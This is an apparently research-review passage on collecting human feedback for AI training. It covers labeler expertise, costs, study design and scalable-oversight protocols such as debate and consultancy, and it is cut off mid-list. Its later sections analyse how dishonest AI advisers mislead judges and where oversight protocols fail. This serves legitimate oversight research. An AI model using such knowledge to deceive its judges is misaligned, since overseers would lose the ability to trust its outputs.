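*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) drops the usual assumption that the noise level is constant. The "expertise problem" is deciding whom to ask, and about what, when reliability depends on both the person and the question, and the learning system doesn't know who is good at what.

In Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulations, β depends on which two clips the labeler compares. Each of the four simulated teachers has an area of expertise, and β falls along a bell curve as the clips get further from it. They used PEBBLE, one of the methods tested in B-Pref, to train agents to balance a pole on a cart and to walk. The maximum reward on each task is 1,000.

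| Who answers, and which pairs | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, pairs the reward model is unsure about | 396 | 259 |
| Most expert teacher, same kind of pairs | 756 | 890 |
| Most expert teacher, similar clips | 580 | 950 |
| Most expert teacher, mix of both criteria | 794 | 939 |

Asking the most expert teacher clearly helped with walking. The evidence that it helped with balancing is weaker than the averages suggest, because each setting had only five runs and the results varied so much that the gain is about 1.7 standard errors. The program also chose teachers using their true β, which Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge nobody would know for real people. The gains are therefore closer to an upper limit on what matching people to questions could achieve.

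The last two rows address a problem that affects comparisons but not ratings. If the two clips in a pair fall in different teachers' areas, no teacher can judge the pair reliably. A teacher rating a single clip only has to know about that clip. When expertise is narrow, a simulation that gives every labeler the same β on every pair hides this advantage of ratings. The problem should be smaller for chatbots, where both answers usually respond to the same question.

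The most reliable labeler isn't always the best one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues point out in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) that a labeler's occasional mistakes can reveal that two options are close in value, which perfect answers can't. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer is most informative about the size of the gap between two options when the labeler gets that pair wrong about 8% of the time.

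Barnett and colleagues simulated restaurant comparisons by 21 teachers with β from 0 to 4. A program that chose the most informative teacher for each question estimated the true preferences more accurately than one that always used the teacher with the highest β. It chose reliable teachers first and less reliable ones later, once it had mostly determined which restaurants were better and still had to estimate by how much.

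This result doesn't justify hiring careless labelers. The program was given every teacher's β, and the simulated teachers made most of their mistakes on close pairs. Someone who lacks subject knowledge can also be wrong about pairs that are far apart, and those mistakes give little information about the size of the gap. Some of the improvement may also have been in the overall scale of the preferences, and that scale doesn't affect which restaurant to recommend.

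### What people believe the system can do

A labeler's knowledge of the system can change which behavior they prefer. For example, a self-driving car might have a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but much worse if it sometimes swerves. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that labelers should base their judgments on the abilities the system will have after training, and not assume that it will be perfect.

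One experiment tested whether labelers' beliefs about a simulated car's driving ability affect their answers. Before labeling, one randomly chosen group watched the car drive safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips of legal driving. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that left less room for error, and the other showed more cautious driving.

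People who had seen the crash had a stronger preference for cautious driving than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw the crash would have given the more cautious answers about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the study doesn't show how far either video would move someone from their usual answers.

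How the researchers filtered the data is a bigger concern. They excluded 113 of 259 people, mostly or entirely through attention checks, and used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Both filters came after the videos. If the crash made people less confident, the remaining groups might differ for reasons other than the beliefs the study was meant to test.

A simulation in the same paper illustrates how a labeler's wrong beliefs about an agent can lower returns. The agent crossed a grid with cliffs, taking random steps at one of four rates, and a simulated labeler judged its paths using a belief about that rate. When the agent never took random steps, a labeler who knew this produced an average return of 7.9, compared with 3.5 for one who thought half the steps were random. Correct beliefs did best at three of the four rates. At the other rate, 10%, assuming that the agent never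 took random steps worked better (3.1 against 1.5).

The easiest precaution when comparing protocols is to show all labelers the same sample of the system's current behavior before they start. Researchers can also ask labelers what they expect the system to do and check whether the answers diverge between protocols over time.

### An expert and a non-expert on the clock

The best way to collect labels can depend on who gives them. Baldridge and Palmer (2009), in *How well does active learning actually work?*, timed two linguists as they labeled the grammatical parts of words in Uspanteko, a Mayan language. The expert was a native speaker of a closely related language and had worked extensively on Uspanteko. The non-expert had plenty of field experience but none with Uspanteko, and used a dictionary.

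Their labels trained a program to do the same task. Baldridge and Palmer selected the text in order, at random, or by taking the clauses where the program's predictions were least certain. In half of the conditions, the program also suggested labels. The table shows how much each condition reduced the program's average error over the first 12,500 seconds (about three and a half hours), compared with the same person working through the text in order without suggestions.

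| Selection | Suggestions | Expert | Non-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Yes | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Random | No | 8.9% | 13.5% |
| Random | Yes | 10.5% | 18.6% |
| Most uncertain | No | 14.2% | 19.2% |
| Most uncertain | Yes | 14.5% | 11.2% |

The best way to select clauses depended on the labeler's expertise only when the program suggested labels. With suggestions, choosing uncertain clauses worked better than random selection for the expert and worse for the non-expert. Without suggestions, it worked better for both. Baldridge and Palmer conclude that the non-expert did best with random selection and suggestions, but over this period the non-expert did slightly better with uncertain clauses and no suggestions.

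One proposed explanation is that the non-expert trusted bad suggestions on hard clauses. However, the non-expert's labels for uncertain clauses matched the reference labels 60% of the time both with and without suggestions. The suggestions may have slowed the non-expert down, or led to mistakes that reinforced the program's own.

The comparison also depended on how effort was measured, because the expert took 4.1 seconds per word part and the non-expert took 8.0. For the same number of word parts labeled, the non-expert with random selection and suggestions appeared to do better than the expert with uncertainty selection and no suggestions, but for the same labeling time the expert was clearly ahead.

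The study also exposed the risk that a calibration task's answer key is wrong. The expert's labels matched the existing reference labels less often than the non-expert's did in five of the six conditions. One reason is that the expert marked 8.7% of word parts as Spanish in origin, compared with 1.0% for the non-expert, and the scoring counted each of these as an error because the reference didn't use that label. When experts disagree with a key, researchers should check the key before concluding that the experts are unreliable.

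Baldridge and Palmer controlled well for practice effects. Each linguist labeled ten clauses under each of the six conditions and repeated this for 56 rounds, so no condition got all of the early or late work. But with only one expert and one non-expert, any difference between them could come from personality or working habits. The study shows that a ranking can change from one person to another, but not how often expertise is the cause.

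### A few good labels or many cheap ones

Expert time can cost many times as much as crowd time. Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, requires pay of at least $8 an hour and recommends at least $12, before its fee. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median advertised rate of $90 an hour for math and science roles open to US residents as of December 4, 2026. Median rates for law, medicine and finance ran from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. Recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Actual pay may differ from these advertised rates.

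At 57 seconds per choice, one comparison costs about 25 cents at $16 an hour, $1.43 at $90 and $6.33 at $400. The earlier condition for when comparisons need less time than demonstrations becomes a condition on cost once it includes the hourly wages, w_D and w_C:

n_C / n_D < (t_D · w_D) / (t_C · w_C)

Suppose a demonstration takes five times as long as a comparison. If the same people do both, comparisons are cheaper as long as fewer than five are needed to replace a demonstration. If experts paid $90 an hour write the demonstrations and crowd workers paid $16 an hour make the comparisons, the wage difference alone raises that limit to about 28.

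*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) uses a similar budget with a single price. A comparison costs 1, a correct answer together with a comparison costs ρ, and the project team chooses how many of each to buy. This states the cost clearly, but ρ combines time with wages, so readers need both the labeling time and the wage to tell how much of the price is due to the protocol.

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied when cheap labels are worth buying. They priced a good label at $1 and a weak one at 10 cents, and trained a language model on questions with two possible answers, using weak labels first and then good ones. The table shows the best mix at each budget.

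| Budget | Accuracy | Weak labels, as a share of all labels |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only weak labels worked best on a very small budget, because the project couldn't afford enough good ones to train on. On a large budget it was best to buy only good labels, and in between, a mix did better than either. At $257, the best mix was roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, which splits the money almost evenly.

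The prices were arbitrary, and the weak labels came from a small language model, not people. That model had first trained on 8,000 correct labels, which would have cost $8,000 at these prices, more than any budget in the table. That cost doesn't matter if the model only stands in for cheap human labelers, but its mistakes may not resemble theirs.

The dollar amounts are also out of date. Mallen and Belrose found some evidence that larger models need fewer good labels, and GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy on one test with only ten good labels. Today's models are much stronger, so the budget at which good labels become the better choice is probably lower for tasks like these. This reasoning doesn't extend to tasks that today's models can't already do.

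More recent work on reward models also suggests that collecting more data does not always help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small starting set brought almost no improvement, while carefully selected comparisons brought steady gains. Its estimate of 10 to 70 cents per human-labeled pair calls for some caution, because several of its authors labeled data without pay and probably knew the guidelines unusually well.

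The value of expertise also depends on the questions. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) draws on Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Only about 5.5% of its comparisons involve questions classed as expert. On a random sample of such data, crowd labels could look almost as good as expert labels even if they were much worse on the expert questions.

### Assigning people to protocols

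The safest design is to take one pool of people who could work under any of the protocols and assign them to protocols at random. If the pool contains both experts and non-experts, researchers should randomize within each group so that every protocol gets the same mix.

Recruiting separately for each protocol can produce different groups of labelers even when the requirements are the same. Prolific cites research in which low pay attracted a narrower range of people and most people expected a higher hourly rate for longer studies. A ten-minute rating job and a thirty-minute demonstration job at the same hourly rate might therefore attract different people. It's better to make the sessions equally long, with more items under the quicker protocol, and to wait until people have signed up before telling them which protocol they will use.

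Having each person use both protocols removes most of the effect of differences between people from the comparison. Suppose accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between protocols. With a separate group for each protocol, the study needs about 126 people in total. If everyone uses both, and people's accuracy under the two protocols has a correlation of 0.6, it needs about 25. The smaller sample is especially useful when the labelers are scarce experts.

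Half of the labelers should start with each protocol, since they may get better with practice or tire. Each labeler should see different items under the two protocols, because they may otherwise remember their earlier answers. Every item should still appear under both protocols across the group, so that neither protocol gets the easier items.

Separate groups of labelers are better when using one protocol changes how people use the other. Someone who has just written a demonstration may prefer outputs that resemble it, and someone who has heard a debate about a question may remember the answer. Reversing the order for half the labelers doesn't fix this if the effect is stronger in one direction. Researchers can check for the effect by analyzing only the data from the protocol each person used first, which amounts to a smaller study with separate groups.

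Some protocols take longer to learn than others, so labelers shouldn't simply get the same number of minutes to practice each one. Researchers can let people practice under each protocol until their accuracy on items with known answers levels off, and include that time in the cost. If a project has time for only a short training session, researchers should test people after it and report that the result applies to beginners.

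Incentives such as hourly pay, feedback and any accuracy bonus should also be the same across protocols. Paying a bonus for correct comparisons but not for correct ratings would encourage people to take more care with comparisons. Researchers should also report how many people quit or failed attention checks under each protocol. If a third of the demonstrators quit, those who remain are probably the most skilled, and measuring them against everyone who made comparisons would favor demonstrations.

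A study needs enough people as well as enough labels. The table shows the standard error of an average accuracy of 76%, again assuming that accuracy varies between people by 10 points.

| People | Labels per person | Total labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |

Collecting ten times as many labels from the same ten people barely reduces the standard error. Treating the first 1,000 labels as independent would give a standard error of only 1.3 points, and a researcher could then easily mistake a difference between people for a difference between protocols.

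A small group may also share tastes that a larger one wouldn't. As a useful check, *PrefMoE* (2026) retrains the reward models on labels from 10, 25, 50 and 100 people. Researchers comparing protocols could do this for each protocol and see whether the same one performs best at every group size.

### When different people are the right choice

Some protocols are meant to change who can do the labeling. Comparing outputs may let a project use crowd workers where writing demonstrations would require doctors, and some assisted-judging protocols aim to let non-experts supervise expert work. If a study tests one of these protocols against another using the same labelers for both, it hides that protocol's main benefit.

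In such cases, it is fair to compare protocols using the labelers each would have in practice, as long as the claim names those labelers. Researchers could claim that comparisons by crowd workers at $16 an hour trained a better model per dollar than demonstrations by doctors at $180 an hour. They couldn't conclude that comparisons are more efficient than demonstrations in general, because the result might reverse if doctors made the comparisons or if wages were different.

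An invented example shows how misleading the general claim can be. Suppose models trained on the same number of hours of work get these scores:

| Labelers | Demonstrations | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80 | 83 |
| Crowd workers | 62 | 74 |

Comparisons do better than demonstrations with both experts and crowd workers. But a study that collected demonstrations from experts and comparisons from crowd workers would find a score of 80 for demonstrations and 74 for comparisons, which could lead researchers to conclude that demonstrations are the better protocol.

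Testing all four combinations is best but may cost too much. Having some of the experts make comparisons is often enough to separate the two effects. In this example, it would show that comparisons beat demonstrations by three points when experts do both, and that experts beat crowd workers by nine points when both groups make comparisons.

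## Comparing AI-assisted oversight: what the judge is given

Hiring experts to compare outputs works only while experts can tell which output is better. AI systems increasingly write programs, proofs and scientific arguments that nobody on a project can check unaided in the time available. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*. Most proposed solutions give the judge some form of assistance.

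AI assistance adds assumptions to a comparison, because the result also depends on how much information each protocol gives the judge and how often the AI adviser is honest. Here, "honest" means that the adviser argues for the correct answer.

### Five ways to advise a judge

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and the judge picks one. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than to refute, which would give the honest side an advantage. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this in three-round debates.

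In *consultancy*, one adviser argues for an answer without an opponent, though the judge can usually ask questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. The researchers assign the adviser's answer, which is wrong half the time.

In *open consultancy*, the adviser chooses which answer to defend. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this baseline. A capable model usually chooses the correct answer, so the judge gets honest advice more often.

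*Double consultancy* gives the judge two advisers who never respond to each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one of its baselines. When the two advisers defend different answers, the judge hears both sides, as in a debate, so comparing double consultancy with debate shows whether the replies add anything. With a *single critique*, the judge reads an answer and one independent assessment of it.

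| Protocol | What the judge reads | Amount, in one study | What that judge knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | A case for each answer, with replies | Three rounds, up to 900 words (Khan and colleagues) | The question and two answers, but not the story they concern |
| Consultancy | One side's case, with replies to questions | Three rounds, up to 900 words (Khan and colleagues) | The same |
| Open consultancy | The adviser's own answer and its defense | An answer and two speeches (Elasky and colleagues) | The whole problem, which the judge is worse at solving |
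| Double consultancy | Two separate cases | Five turns from each adviser (Jiang and colleagues) | The whole question, which the judge usually gets wrong alone |
| Single critique | An answer and one assessment | One critique (Elasky and colleagues) | The whole problem, which the judge is worse at solving |

Researchers choose how much material the judge gets and what the judge knows, so two studies of "debate" can give the judge very different jobs. The last three rows have no reading times because the judges were language models. A person could take much longer to read five turns from each of two advisers than to read one critique.

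### How the baseline decides the result

Suppose a judge believes an honest adviser 90% of the time and rejects a dishonest one 40% of the time. If h is the share of cases in which the adviser is honest, the judge's accuracy is:

Accuracy = 0.9 · h + 0.4 · (1 − h)

The judge is right 65% of the time when the adviser is honest half the time, and 85% of the time when the adviser is honest 90% of the time. A debate that gives 75% accuracy therefore beats the first baseline by ten points and loses to the second by ten, although the judge is equally good at spotting lies in both. The debate and the adviser give the same accuracy when the adviser is honest 70% of the time.

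A judge who believed everything would be right 50% of the time with the first adviser and 90% with the second. So when the adviser is usually honest, the judge in this example is less accurate than one who trusts every answer. In 100 cases, the judge catches four of the ten wrong answers but rejects nine of the 90 right ones. The accuracy of blind trust is therefore worth reporting as a baseline, along with the judge's accuracy without advice.

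The fair honesty rate depends on the claim being tested. Michael and colleagues meant their half-honest consultant as a worst case, to represent an AI system that has learned to sound right. That is a reasonable test of whether a protocol protects judges from deception, but it doesn't show that debate would give better labels than having a typical model explain its answer.

The calculation also assumes the judge's trust stays the same. A person who knows an adviser is nearly always right will probably believe it more often, including when it is wrong.

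### Two experiments with human judges

Michael et al. and Khan et al. ran the best-known tests of debate with human judges. Both used questions about science fiction stories. Only the advisers could read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations that software had checked against the text.

| | Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Khan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers | People, mostly student debaters | GPT-4 Turbo |
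| Judges | Members of the same group of 19 people | 21 people, selected from 30 |
| Reading per round | Up to 1,500 characters | Up to 300 words |
| Rounds | Judge decides when to stop | Three |
| Accuracy without advice | Not tested | 60% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 74% | 78% |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% | 88% |

Both studies gave each debater half as many words or characters per round as a consultant, so debate and consultancy had the same total limit. Khan and colleagues introduced this rule partway through a series of trial experiments, to rule out length as the reason debates won. Debate did better than consultancy in every experiment that included both.

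The studies limited text and rounds more than time. Michael and colleagues took a small amount off the judge's score for each extra round. Khan and colleagues report over 1,000 hours of judging for about 6,500 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each.

Michael and colleagues report that debates were 68% as long as consultancies. This matches the ratio of rounds, which averaged 2.7 for debates and 4.0 for consultancies. But debaters wrote more per round. Multiplying the average number of rounds by the average characters per round gives about 3,600 characters of argument per debate and 4,000 per consultancy, so the reduction in reading was closer to 11% than 32%.

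Debate's ten-point advantage in the 2023 study also depends on a baseline in which consultants were honest half the time. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time. Since overall accuracy with consultants was 74%, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If judges kept behaving this way, consultancy would be as accurate as debate if consultants were honest 86% of the time.

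The evidence in that study is also weaker than a randomized comparison's, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the participants changed over those months. The difference between the protocols was barely significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, debate's advantage disappeared, with 78% accuracy against 80% for consultancy. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

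Khan and colleagues had a larger sample and more skillful AI advisers, and found a clear advantage for debate when judges read finished transcripts (p = 0.001). Letting judges take part in the debates didn't improve their accuracy. In 74% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence.

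This makes the hidden story central to both results. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier work debate's advantage shrank when judges could read the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from debaters finding evidence for the judge. The two experiments are good evidence that opponents help people who lack a document. They provide less evidence about whether opponents help people who have all the information but can't follow the reasoning, which is the harder problem with highly capable AI systems.

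### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object to using judge accuracy at all. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are usually right on many questions, OpenTrust could beat most real protocols on accuracy while providing no oversight.

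They also consider the usual baselines unfair. A judge without advice has less information than one who hears a debate. Half the time, a judge with a randomly assigned consultant hears only the wrong side, so hearing both sides unsurprisingly works better. Open consultancy avoids this, but its accuracy depends on how honest today's models are.

Their alternative is the *agent score difference*, which measures how much better an AI system does with the judge by arguing for the truth:

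Agent score difference = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the correct answer after the system argues for it. In a separate run, the system argues for the wrong answer, and p_false is the probability the judge gives to that answer. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A positive difference means the system does better by arguing for the correct answer than for the wrong one.

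OpenTrust scores zero because the judge is certain of whatever the system says. If we treat the earlier judge's rates of belief as probabilities, consultancy scores ln(0.9) − ln(0.6), or 0.41. The debate with 75% accuracy scores ln(0.75) − ln(0.25), or 1.10. Consultancy's score doesn't depend on how often the adviser is honest, so the choice between a half-honest and a mostly honest adviser no longer affects the ranking.

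Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school math problems. The judge was GPT-4o mini, and the advisers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They tested the two Claude models with and without a calculator. For this experiment, they replaced the logarithms with a score based on squared errors, which has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
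| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge without advice | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Under this scoring rule, the judge without advice gave the correct answer an average probability of about 81%, and debates in which both sides spoke at once raised this to about 85%. A four-point improvement on 100 easy problems with a single judge model is weak evidence for debate.

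Consultancy did much worse, which Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute to the judge's conversation with the adviser. But the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. The advisers who gave a single argument had the same prompt as the debaters, so either the conversation or the prompt could explain why consultancy did worse.

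The researchers acknowledge that the measure works only if current models can argue convincingly for wrong answers when told to, because a model that argues for them poorly will make any protocol look good. They also warn that averages can hide rare, catastrophic failures.

The measure suits choosing a training signal, since training pushes a system toward whatever the judge rewards. It doesn't replace accuracy when the goal is to get correct labels from an existing model. In that case, a project should estimate how often its model is right and test the judge with the model right that often.

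### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with open consultancy, so neither protocol forced a model to defend an answer it had rejected. A *proposer* solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate version, a *critic* (the same model in a different role) said whether it agreed, and both then gave two speeches. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the people in the story experiments, the judge could see the whole problem.

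The problems were 976 programming tasks from CodeContests+ and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver works out the rule behind a few example grids. A computer can check the answers to both.

The researchers measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for incorrect solutions combines the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect solutions the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for correct solutions. Macro-F1 guards against the OpenTrust problem. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything is 74% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

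The table shows how many points debate added to macro-F1, on a scale of 0 to 100. "Checking" is the share of reviewed correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarizing what others had said.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate | Checking, consultancy | Checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
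| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three of the five pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where it helped, the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. This matters for training because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad reasoning.

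Elasky and colleagues propose that for a critic to help, it must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check its claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique. Models found checking easier than solving in all five pairings, so that alone isn't enough to produce a gain.

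This is a useful hypothesis, but it comes from the same five pairings it explains. Both parts failed in the same two cases, so the data can't show whether the failure of just one would be enough to remove the gain. The researchers acknowledge that the small number of pairings is a limitation.

The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense and to work through an example before deciding. Removing these instructions and a few others roughly halved the gain for the largest Qwen pairing. The researchers also tried a stronger judge:

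| Judge | Prompt | Open consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate scored between 83 and 85 throughout, while consultancy rose by almost 13 points. About half of the original gain therefore came from a prompt that lowered consultancy's score. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate for this pairing. They didn't repeat the puzzle experiments with a simpler prompt, so the gains of 14.0 and 15.7 points there may also be too high.

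The replies in the debates added almost nothing. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening position agreed with judges of the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. For the largest Qwen pairing, this shorter version scored 84.6, against 83.3 for the full debate. If a study compared only full debate with consultancy, readers would attribute to the whole exchange a benefit that one critique provides with less work.

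Double consultancy, which instead gives the judge more advice from the proposer's side, made no significant difference for the largest Qwen pairing and lowered the score by 5.6 points for the smallest. This suggests that the critic's independent assessment helped, rather than the extra computation and text alone.

In the three successful pairings, the judge with a critic scored within three points of the critic's own verdicts, so the developers could have got similar labels by asking the critic directly. The reason to keep a weaker judge is that people may trust it more than the critic. The experiment shows that a weak judge can make use of a good critic, but it didn't test whether the judge can resist a dishonest one, because none of the critics were instructed to deceive.

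### Advisers who are allowed to agree

Debaters have to keep defending their side even if the opponent convinces them. Jiang and colleagues tested a protocol called *disagreement resolution*, in which two models with different answers look for the main point they disagree on. After each turn, either model can switch to the other's answer. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives the final answer.

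The test used 620 hard multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers had started with the correct answer. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B. The table gives average accuracy for each pair of advisers.

| Method | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
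| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |
| Always believing the better adviser | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 points overall, but debate was a weak baseline. One of the two advisers was always right, so choosing between them at random would give 50% accuracy. Double consultancy beat debate with both pairs of advisers, and beat disagreement resolution with one pair.

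Always believing the stronger adviser gave the highest overall accuracy. A project could use this rule only if it already knew which model was better at the questions being asked, but the result shows how little the protocols gained from the judge. Only the GLM and Kimi pair did better together than its stronger member did alone.

When the advisers agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Disagreement resolution thus makes the judge's job easier mostly by letting the advisers decide. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to find the truth, and acknowledge that they can agree on a wrong answer. Weaker judges did better with disagreement resolution than with debate, but stronger judges did about three points worse.

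Judges also had less to read in many of the discussions, which ended after one or two turns, while debates always ran for five. This could be an advantage for human judges that accuracy alone doesn't capture. But a comparison that assumes honest advisers can't show that disagreement resolution is safer than debate, since the main reason to use debate is to protect against dishonest advice.

### Judges who expect the AI system to be right

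Most of these experiments start with a judge who has no reason to favor either answer. Real judges often know the AI system's answer and know that the system is usually right. They may then give too much weight to evidence that supports that answer, a tendency psychologists call *confirmation bias*.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested this with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from a chatbot. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was usually but not always right. It had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants spent about seven minutes on each question.

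People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time with the chatbot, significantly below the chatbot's own 75%. A study that compared only assisted and unassisted people would report a gain of 16 points, even though people would have done better by accepting every answer the chatbot gave. The example of the adviser who is honest nine times in ten shows the same pattern.

Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before talking to the chatbot. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. The arguments did help when the chatbot was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. People who read both arguments also moved less toward the chatbot's answer, and their stated confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

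Recchia and colleagues report that GPT-4 wrote the arguments and that the conversations were with the older GPT-3.5. The group that read the arguments therefore had help from a stronger model as well as a different procedure. Using GPT-3.5 for the arguments too would have tested more cleanly whether seeing both sides reduces bias.

In another experiment, people researched GPT-4's answers online, and half also had research advice from the model. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. More time and information don't necessarily make a judge more skeptical.

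Background knowledge can also make assistance look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people did worse after longer conversations. Some may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy stops working when the system can answer every question the judge can, so researchers should record what judges can answer before they get help.

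### Language models as stand-in judges

Human judging is slow, so most recent studies use a weaker language model as the judge. Like the simulated labelers used in reward learning, it may be realistic under one protocol and not under another. Khan and colleagues tested people and language models on the same task:

| Judge | No advice | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's advantage over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
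| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

Human and language model judges were both more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but the gap was more than twice as large for the model. With debate, the model was 12 points less accurate than people, and with consultancy it was 24 points less accurate. Adding the same amount to the model's accuracy under every protocol therefore can't correct its results.

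Language models also make errors that people make less often. In the 2024 experiments, they preferred longer arguments and sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified. Their verdicts could change with the order of the answers. They were also overconfident, while people tended to be underconfident. Khan and colleagues limited the length of arguments and ran each debate in both orders to reduce these effects. If a study corrects for such biases under only one protocol, that protocol has a better judge.

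Giving the model a persona based on a human judge doesn't make it a reliable substitute either. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims (2025)* reports that language models with such personas were more accurate than the human judges. With debate, their accuracy reached 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. The human judges had no such personalized debates, so they and the models were given different material. Even if the material had been the same, using a model that is more accurate than people would overstate how well people could use the protocol.

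A stand-in's knowledge is hard to control as well. Michael and colleagues point out that their stories are in the public domain and were probably in GPT-4's training data. A language model might therefore remember the plot of a story, whereas a person who hasn't read it depends on the advisers. Testing the model without advice can reveal this. Khan and colleagues' model scored close to chance in such a test.

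A model can match people's overall accuracy as a judge and still be a poor stand-in for them. Suppose people believe honest advisers 90% of the time and reject dishonest ones 40% of the time, while a model judges both correctly 65% of the time. People and the model both score 65% when the adviser is honest half the time, but when the adviser is honest 90% of the time, people score 85% and the model still scores 65%. Before using the model in a larger study, researchers should therefore compare it with people separately on honest and dishonest advice, under every protocol.

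### Human error in formal guarantees

Some researchers try to prove that a protocol works instead of testing it on today's models. These proofs also depend on an assumption about the labeler. In formal analyses of debate by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a person occasionally gives a judgment to the algorithm running the protocol. In the proofs, that judgment defines the correct answer, so the person can't be wrong. This makes sense for questions about what someone prefers, but for questions of fact it rules out mistakes the person could make.

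Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, instead allow the person to make mistakes. An AI system makes a claim, and a person checks parts of it one at a time. The analysis uses two limits on what can go wrong in each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
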